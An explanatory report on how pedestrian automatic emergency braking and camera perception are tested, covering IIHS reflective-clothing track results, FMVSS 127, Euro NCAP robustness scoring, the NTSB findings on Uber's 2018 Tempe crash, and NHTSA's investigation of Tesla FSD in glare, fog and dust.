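Retroreflective material sends light back toward its source, so it looks bright to a driver sitting behind the headlights. Strips on a pedestrian's joints also move in a pattern that drivers quickly recognize as a person walking.

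Light towers set the lighting at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The researchers tested all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting with low beams, then added a 13th with high beams, black clothing and no road lighting. The Forester hit the dummy in one run, which was 2% of its total, so it made between 40 and 66 runs, or three to five per combination if the researchers spread them evenly.

| Average reduction in speed | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
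|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothing, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothing, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |
| **Runs with a collision, all combinations** | 84% | 88% | 2% |

A collision rate doesn't measure how hard the car hit. With the dummy in black and high beams on, the Mazda slowed from 40 km/h to an average of about 13 km/h, and the Honda to 24 km/h. The Mazda slowed more than the Honda in both of the black-clothing rows, yet it had the higher collision rate overall. If each car made about 50 runs, the difference in collision rates is only two runs.

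The Forester's single collision happened with reflective strips and 10 lux of lighting, and Collision Repair Mag reports that the car still slowed by more than 80%. One collision is too few to show that the Forester has more trouble with reflective strips than with other clothing. Its overall results show that the task was possible for a production car in 2023, so the limits of the technology don't fully explain the other two cars' failures.

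More road lighting did not always help the Mazda. Kidd and Spivey found that it did better with more light when the dummy wore black. But Motor1 reports that it slowed much more with 10 lux and did much worse with 20, presumably when the dummy wore something else.

### When visible clothing makes a car fail

With no road lighting, the Mazda slowed by 30% for a dummy in plain black clothing, but it did not slow at all with reflective strips on the same clothing. The strips would have made the dummy easier for a human driver to see. Many road workers and emergency crews wear reflective strips, and they often have to stand in the road. SMIRK's monitor had a similar weakness in a simulator, where it tended to reject the construction worker.

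Nobody outside the companies knows the cause. Kidd suggests that the moving strips confounded the sensors, and the paper concludes that the hardware may be insufficient or the algorithms too brittle. The strips may have been so bright that the camera lost the outline of the body, which would be a hardware problem. Or the training data may have contained few people with reflective strips, which would make them an underrepresented subgroup. A track test can't distinguish these explanations because the car fails to brake in either case. The manufacturer could distinguish them by replaying the recorded camera images through the detector.

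An average over clothing would hide this kind of failure. Suppose a car always stops for people in ordinary clothes and never for people wearing reflective strips. If one pedestrian in 500 wears strips, the car hits only 0.2% of pedestrians. At a roadworks site where half the people on foot wear them, it hits 50%. Weighting the four outfits equally would give a collision rate of 25%, which shows that there is a problem but not who is in danger. An average would also hide the failure with strips for the Honda and Mazda, because both cars hit pedestrians so often overall that the collisions involving strips would not stand out.

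The study used one adult dummy at one speed, so it doesn't show how these cars respond to a child in reflective clothing. Three models are also too few to estimate how common the weakness is among cars on the road.

### Fewer crashes, but not on dark roads

Crash statistics show a similar gap between average performance and performance in the dark. According to RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*, earlier IIHS research by Cicchino found that pedestrian emergency braking was associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes of all severities and 30% fewer injury crashes. At night without artificial lighting, the odds of a pedestrian crash were no different for cars with and without the system. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* calls the effect on dark roads negligible and notes that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen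 at night.

A 27% reduction in crashes therefore need not mean 27% fewer deaths. If a quarter of pedestrian crashes happen on dark roads, where the system prevents none, it must prevent 36% of the others to reach 27% overall. If half of all deaths happen on dark roads and the system prevents 36% of the other half, it prevents only 18% of deaths.

These estimates cover real pedestrians and drivers, which no track test does. But cars with and without the system may also differ in other ways, such as who drives them, and the margin of error could hide a small benefit on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey date the research to 2022, so it can't include the 2023 models they tested. Crash data always have this delay, while a track test can reveal a weakness before a model has been in many crashes.

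### What FMVSS 127 requires

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) included darkness in its legal standard for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which it issued in May 2024. IIHS had asked for this after finding that existing systems performed poorly in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the standard covers new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

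The standard sets different requirements for vehicles and pedestrians:

| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking must work at speeds up to | 90 mph | 45 mph |
| Result required in the track tests | no contact, at up to 62 mph | no contact |
| Lighting | – | daylight and darkness |

The pedestrian tests use adult and child dummies. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records a November 2024 amendment that corrected an error in this scenario. The car must also warn the driver if the system malfunctions, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

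The first row requires a car to apply the brakes but not to avoid contact, so a car could meet it at 90 mph and still hit the vehicle ahead. Higher speeds also make detection harder, because the car has to recognize the pedestrian from farther away. A car with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph.

Under a no-contact rule, hitting a dummy at 13 km/h counts the same as hitting it at 40 km/h. The rule suits a legal minimum because the result is easy to verify. But it gives manufacturers no credit for partial progress, and buyers can't use it to compare two cars that both fail.

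The standard's timetable is still unsettled. Carmakers' main US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of 2030.

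NHTSA's two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking deadline is only a proposed rule. As Harris and colleagues explained before its publication, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. FenderBender's headline and the title of NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, both suggest that the extension is already in force.

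NHTSA justified the delay by citing preliminary tests of 2025 models in which systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be prohibited from selling them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. The two sides can agree on the test results, but they disagree about whether a fixed deadline would force manufacturers to improve their systems or would keep cars off the market.

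### Children at night in the Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but they cover many more conditions and give partial credit. The table lists the three scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. Two other groups of tests use an adult dummy, which walks along the road in one group and crosses while the car turns in the other.

| Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Meeting points | Points, day and night |
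|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the near side | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 5 | 1.0 |
| Adult running from the far side | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 5 | 1.0 |
| Child running from behind parked vehicles | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 3 | 2.0 |

Car speeds rise in steps of 10 km/h, so the child scenario has 18 combinations by day and 18 at night. On a track, testers can stage a partly hidden child at night whenever they need to, while street photographs contain very few such cases. This is useful because detectors have missed children much more often than adults in image tests. The child scenario also carries half the points in the table, far more than children's share of pedestrians, so a car that never brakes for children would lose half the points.

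A single dummy still represents all children. Its size and movement follow a published standard, so good results show that a car stops for this dummy, but testers can only infer that it would stop for real children of other sizes.

Euro NCAP gives each combination of speed and meeting point a color based on the impact speed. In its example for a car driving at 60 km/h, no contact is green and earns the full sub-score. An impact at up to 10 km/h earns 0.75, one at up to 20 km/h earns 0.5, one at up to 30 km/h earns 0.25, and a faster one earns nothing.

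Testing every combination would take too long, so the manufacturer first predicts a color for each one. Euro NCAP then picks a few at random to check, excluding those predicted to get the worst color. For each pedestrian scenario, by day or night, it checks three combinations in the standard range and two in a harder "extended" range.

A car that braked hard for everything would also avoid the dummy, so a test needs some check on false alarms. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test, its manufacturer must provide evidence that false braking is rare in normal driving, and Euro NCAP may run scenarios in which the car should not brake. False braking is a real danger for heavy trucks at least. Land Line reports an NHTSA investigation into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead, in some cases stopping completely in a traffic lane.

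### Small changes to a standard test

In 2026, Euro NCAP began testing whether cars still perform well when conditions differ slightly from the standard test. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to a narrow set of tests can score highly but do worse after small, realistic changes. Their main example is a scenario in which the car ahead brakes. It used to have four test cases, which combined two following distances with two rates of braking, all with the same combination of speeds and the same meeting point. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven meeting points.

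Euro NCAP also adds variations that it calls robustness layers. One group changes how the car or dummy moves. In one variation from *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the adult dummy from the near side moves at 8 km/h instead of 5. If the meeting point is 25% of the way across a 1.8-metre-wide car, the dummy is in front of the car for 0.20 seconds before impact instead of 0.32. Other variations start the dummy closer to the road or change its direction by 10 or 20 degrees. Euro NCAP picks one variation at random for each scenario and tests it on the track.

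The second group affects perception directly and includes rain and fog, low sun, headlights from another car, roadside clutter, and changes to obstructions or to the dummy's appearance. Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data from real driving for these conditions. It can ask for track tests of darkness, headlight glare, clutter and obstructions, but the protocol includes no track test of appearance.

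Palao and colleagues tried many variations on up to four cars while developing the rules. Changes to movement caused problems more often than changes to perception. Yet some cars that did well in the standard test braked much less when testers added a parked car or traffic cones, or partly hid the pedestrian. These results are exploratory and cover too few cars to show how common such failures are.

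The researchers also tried a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress on the adult dummy. The final rules rely on manufacturers' data for clothing instead of track tests, so a car could have the weakness that IIHS found and still pass Euro NCAP's track tests. The data must show that the system remains available with people of different appearance, but the rules allow some loss of performance.

Even a car that fails every variation loses few points. About 80% of the score comes from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from robustness layers. The child scenario offers 0.25 points for all its layers, day and night combined. If ten layers apply, the appearance layer is worth 0.025 points, compared with 2.0 for the standard tests. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating, and they expect to give robustness more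 weight in future. They also accept that relying on manufacturers' data means this part of the program is not fully independent.

### Tuning to a published test

Manufacturers need to know the rules in advance for a rating to be fair, and laboratories need fixed dummies and speeds to reproduce one another's results. But publishing these details lets manufacturers optimize for them. Without cheating, they can include the standard dummy in their training data, adjust the braking rule to the test speeds and check every combination before the official test. This has the same effect as choosing a model by its score on a test set, which then no longer shows how well the model handles new data.

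A large drop in performance after a small change to the test is consistent with tuning but doesn't prove it, since a system can be brittle even if nobody optimized it for the test. The cause makes little difference to the buyer, because either way the published score overstates how well the car will do on the road.

Tuning can also be useful. IIHS says manufacturers are working on night performance because its ratings now emphasize it. If a rating included reflective strips, manufacturers would probably fix that failure too, and road workers would be safer. The test would then be less informative about how a car handles other unfamiliar clothing. IIHS's clothing results were informative partly because nobody had designed a 2023 car to pass that test.

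Wider ranges make it harder to tune a car to the test, because a car that does well at every speed and meeting point is close to doing well in general. Although the full list of cases is public, random selection prevents a manufacturer from preparing only for the ones that testers will check. Testers could also keep some outfits and objects secret until after the test and replace them each year. Manufacturers might object that they can't prepare for an unknown requirement, so these tests may work better as published research than as part of a rating.

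Random checks also have to discourage exaggerated predictions. Suppose a scenario has 12 combinations in its standard range, and a car avoids the dummy in ten and hits it at full speed in two. An honest prediction earns 83% of the points. If the manufacturer claims success in all 12 without supporting simulations, three random checks miss both bad combinations 55% of the time, and the car gets full points. With one failed check it gets 67%, and with two it gets nothing. The exaggerated prediction therefore earns 82% on average, only slightly less than the honest one.

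### What a few runs can show

Track tests are slow, so each condition gets only a few runs. If a car avoids the dummy in all three runs, its true collision rate in that condition could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. After five successful runs out of five, the bound is 45%. The Forester collided once in about 50 runs, so its true rate, averaged over the tested combinations, could be as high as about 9%. The tests used one dummy and presumably one car of each model, so these bounds apply only to those.

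It takes fewer test runs to show that a braking system fails than to show that it is reliable. If a car never slows for a dummy wearing reflective strips in several runs, it has a serious problem with that dummy and clothing, even if nobody knows its exact collision rate.

Euro NCAP's rule for repeat runs makes it easier for an unreliable car to pass. If a standard test gives a worse result than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that succeeds in 80% of runs therefore has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8² = 93% chance of passing a check, and about an 80% chance of passing all three standard checks in a scenario. The rule protects manufacturers from losing points because of one faulty run, but a safety engineer may need to know that the car failed one run out of three.

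Simulation can supply many more runs, and Euro NCAP accepts simulated predictions for changes in speed and position if they agree well enough with its track tests. Manufacturers must provide data from real driving, not simulation, for the perception layers, such as fog, glare and clothing.

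## Two crash investigations: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in poor visibility

A crash on a public road can involve a case that testers did not include in their test suite. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision.

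### What the Uber car detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's record of the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and cameras. It was driving itself at about 71 km/h (44 mph) in the right-hand lane, at night, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how the system labeled her and the path it predicted for her.

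| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
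| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds, the system detected that the plan was no longer possible and a collision was imminent. It delayed braking for one second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph).

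### How each new label erased her path

A system needs at least two positions of an object to compute its velocity. Suppose a lidar places an object 8.0, 7.3 and 6.6 metres to the left of the car's path at half-second intervals. The object is moving toward the path at 1.4 m/s and will reach it in 4.7 seconds. If the system deletes the first two positions, the object could be someone walking toward the path, someone walking away or a parked bicycle.

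Uber's system discarded earlier positions in this way whenever it changed an object's label. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the system then gave the object a typical goal for its new label. The system normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Herzberg's label changed so often that the system kept returning to these assumptions, and both were wrong for someone walking across the road.

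The system also assigned no goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the pedestrian's measured velocity if the label stayed "pedestrian". It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB did not establish why her labels kept changing. A person pushing a bicycle has features of two classes, and this may have contributed, but the investigators didn't test it.

The usual detection scores would not have revealed the fault. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, but never labelled her a pedestrian. It would be scored as detecting her at that point if any label counted, and as missing her in every frame if only "pedestrian" counted. Neither score would include the 4.4 seconds it then took to predict that she would be fully in the car's path, during which the car travelled about 85 metres. A tester could measure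 this delay directly, along with the number of times each object's label changes.

The delay left the car without enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in time with a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed almost 27 metres to stop, even at the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s².

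### A pedestrian missing from the specification

The NTSB found that Uber's software was not designed to anticipate pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, although the company knew about them. Its cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and several of its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's operator training also covered people who cross in the middle of a block, and operators had to respond to motorized dummies on a closed course.

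The system's ODD did not exclude the hazard either. Uber limited testing to mapped roads, speeds of up to 72 km/h and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed it at any time of day or night. A person crossing mid-block in Tempe was a normal event within those limits. In ISO 21448 terms, it was a known triggering condition.

If testers derive their cases from a design that assumes pedestrians appear only at crosswalks, they will test pedestrians only at crosswalks. The system could pass every test and still fail on the street in Tempe. A larger test set with the same assumption or a better average score would not help. Testers need a list of hazards that doesn't depend on the design. The guide words that computer-vision researchers borrowed from chemical engineering would have identified this hazard, because combining "pedestrian position" with "where else" leads to a person outside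 a crosswalk.

The model also failed to recognize a person with a bicycle. Uber could have found this weakness with a test specification that included people crossing the road anywhere. The specification would also have needed a pass criterion based on the predicted path, because the system in Tempe would have passed a test that required only a detection.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks posed by the system's limitations, including its inability to label Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The agency accepted that a system under development would make errors, but criticized Uber for not anticipating them and adding more layers of protection.

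### Braking, false alarms and the operator

Uber had removed some of those layers. Its system delayed emergency braking for one second because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. If maximum braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed. It also did not alert the operator when the delay began.

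The wait itself probably made only a modest difference to the impact speed, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, immediate braking would have reduced it to about 37 km/h.

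Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organization, drove a standard XC90 toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided it or slowed substantially.

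The remaining protection was an attentive operator, which SMIRK's safety case also relied on. Uber's operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation.

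Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and can predict pedestrians crossing at any point on the road. In a simulation based on the recorded sensor data, the September 2018 version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation combined all the changes, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It is also weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians, because the developers already knew the details of this crash.

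### From four Tesla crashes to nine

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The system has much the same purpose as the OOD detectors that researchers test on street scenes, but it runs in production cars, where the driver must respond to the warning.

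NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that four Teslas crashed with FSD in use after entering areas with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car that killed the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y, and the other three were Model 3s.

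By the time NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. Its closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives these findings for the crashes it had reviewed:

- FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.
- In additional crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
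- By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented the three crashes, and nobody outside the company appears to have tested it on them. Nine crashes are too few to estimate how often the update would help. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, three of nine would be consistent with the update helping in about 7% to 70% of cases. But Tesla's estimate implies that the update would have made no difference in most of the known crashes.

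The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla didn't submit its report on the crash to NHTSA until seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing the update the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and, on the same day, opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It has concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

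NHTSA has also changed how it describes the problem. In 2024, it was investigating whether the system reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026, the alleged defect has been that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its perception and to warn the driver. A perception model could therefore perform as well as any camera allows in fog and still be part of a defective system, if the system gave the driver no useful warning.

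### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter legally demanding information in 24 numbered requests. Several of these requests could also serve as a specification for testing any camera system in poor visibility.

| Measurement | Details requested |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance | In clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare |
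| Maximum classification distance | In the same four conditions |
| Accuracy of relative speed | In the same four conditions |
| Time to recognize degradation | From when the obscured area first comes into view |
| Time to warn | From the first detection of the condition to the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages |
| Limits of the monitor | Conditions in which it keeps driving, conditions in which it disengages, and conditions it cannot recognize |
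| Errors of the monitor | Correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, with the alarm threshold |
| Data behind the monitor | Size of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust |

Separate distances for detection and classification would have been useful in Tempe, where Uber's system detected Herzberg at 107 metres but never classified her correctly.

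The times matter because a driver needs time to take over. At 110 km/h, a driver who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop. If fog reduces the distance at which the system can detect a stopped car to 60 metres, a driver warned at that point will hit the car at about the moment they start to brake, so the system has to warn about the fog itself. At the same speed, a car reaches a dust cloud 150 metres ahead in 4.9 seconds. If the system takes 3 seconds to recognize the dust and another half-second to sound the alert, the driver has 1.4 seconds before entering the cloud.

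NHTSA also asked Tesla to give the severity of each condition where known, such as fog density or visibility range. If Tesla has no measurements, it must provide comparable test data or explain in detail how it expects performance to change and why. A manufacturer that leaves an entry blank therefore reveals that it has not tested the condition.

The list would need some changes to serve as a test plan. A single lucky detection could set the "maximum" detection distance, so the distance at which the system detects 95% of objects would be a better measure. NHTSA also doesn't specify which object to detect, although a system may detect a truck much farther away than a child. The distance requests omit dust, which played a part in the crashes. They also omit darkness. Track tests have shown that headlights don't always compensate for darkness, although the letter treats it as something a car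 may overcome with them.

Error counts also need to be broken down by visibility condition. NHTSA asks how many examples in the data show fog, glare or dust, but doesn't explicitly ask for the monitor's errors in each one, so good results in glare could hide misses in dust.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The letter asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of how this affected drivers. A test that checks only whether the system displayed an alert would not detect this change, even though drivers could overlook the new alert more easily.

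### How missing labels hide crashes

To find crashes that happened in fog with FSD in use, an analyst needs to know the visibility and whether FSD was on. If either label is missing, the search misses the crash. For example, if 100 such crashes have occurred, and the records include the state of FSD for 80% of them and the visibility for 50%, the search finds only 40, assuming the gaps are unrelated. If the company later improves its labeling, the number of fog crashes will appear to rise even if the cars have not changed.

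Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying and analyzing crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA has not established how many crashes are missing, or that Tesla left any out deliberately.

The problem resembles that of the chest drains in X-rays, where a dangerous subgroup stayed hidden until a radiologist labeled it. A car company also has to avoid searching only for crashes in which the car itself reported poor visibility, because that would miss the ones in which the monitor failed. NHTSA's definition in the July letter avoids this by including crashes in which a later assessment found poor visibility or a customer alleged it.

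Outsiders can't use public records to group Tesla's crashes by visibility or compare one version of FSD with the next. Tesla has submitted nearly 4,000 crash reports under a federal order, about 85% of the industry's total, but asks the government to withhold the crash description and software version in virtually all of them. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, explains that the order covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and somebody was hurt or killed, or a vehicle needed towing. A minor collision in fog may therefore never enter the database.

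### Nine crashes don't give a rate

As Lambert acknowledges, Tesla's high number of reports doesn't by itself show that its systems are more dangerous, because its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than those of any other carmaker. Likewise, the nine crashes don't by themselves show that FSD is more dangerous in poor visibility, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far cars drove with FSD in those conditions.

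In a hypothetical example, cars drive a billion miles with FSD, 1% of them in poor visibility, and have nine crashes in those conditions. Dividing the nine crashes by all miles gives 0.009 crashes per million miles, but dividing by the 10 million miles in poor visibility gives 0.9, which is a hundred times as high. Judging whether 0.9 is high would also require the crash rate for people driving similar cars without FSD in the same conditions.

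In the July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and by whether the driver used FSD, another assistance feature or no assistance. These figures would allow an overall comparison of crash rates, but not a rate for fog or glare, because the request doesn't divide the miles by visibility. Drivers may switch FSD off when they see fog, so FSD's share of miles in fog may differ from its share of all miles.

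The investigation is useful even without a crash rate. If several drivers received a warning too late to react, the warning system has a weakness, however rare such events are. But the crash count alone can't show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than an unaided driver in fog.

### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as writing that vision had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive with their eyes. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it says eliminates the loss of performance in glare. We can't tell from the nine crashes whether radar would have helped, because NHTSA has not published a comparison. Extra sensors don't guarantee that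 a car will avoid a crash, since Uber's car in Tempe detected Herzberg with both lidar and radar.

Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make a car autonomous. But Tesla has posted that FSD can drive "in whiteout conditions", and Musk has posted that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA lists 15 public examples of such claims and asks Tesla whether each is consistent with what FSD was designed to do and with what it has done in tests or on the road.

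NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect, and its letter still uses the term "alleged defect". An engineering analysis means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Jalopnik adds that this stage often precedes a recall. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due by August 12, 2026, though the company could ask for more time and for its answers to be kept confidential. Land Line found 55 documents in the public file earlier in the year, and nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

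The analysis still seems to be open, since a Digital Trends article written after October 13, 2026 lists no outcome. On that date, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and no one has established that poor visibility played a part, so the crash doesn't belong with the nine.

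### Checking a test suite against the road

After a crash, developers can check their test suite by looking for cases that resemble the crash and seeing how the system scored on them. If there are none, the suite's list of hazards is incomplete. Uber's design suggests this was true for people crossing in the middle of a block. If the system failed similar cases, the mistake was deploying it anyway. If it passed them, the test conditions must have differed from the road in some important way. For example, artificial fog may have been easier than real dust. Outsiders can't tell which of these applies to the Tesla crashes because they haven't seen the test suite or the scores.

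Developers should then add variations of the crash to their tests, as well as the crash itself. Replaying one recording until the system passes shows only that it can handle that recording. Volvo's 20 variations of Herzberg's path are a better example to follow, especially if developers hold some back until they have finished the new software.

Waiting for crashes is a poor way to find a perception model's gaps, because the first crash to reveal one may kill somebody. The 37 crashes and incidents that NTSB lists for Uber's cars in the 18 months before Tempe include none in which a car hit a pedestrian. Even if all 50,000 trips on the route had been independent and automated, a record without such a collision would support only the claim that the risk was below about one in 17,000 trips. It would also reflect the combined performance of the car and its operator. If an operator braked in time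 for a pedestrian the software had missed, that failure would not appear in the crash statistics, so developers need to review those takeovers too.
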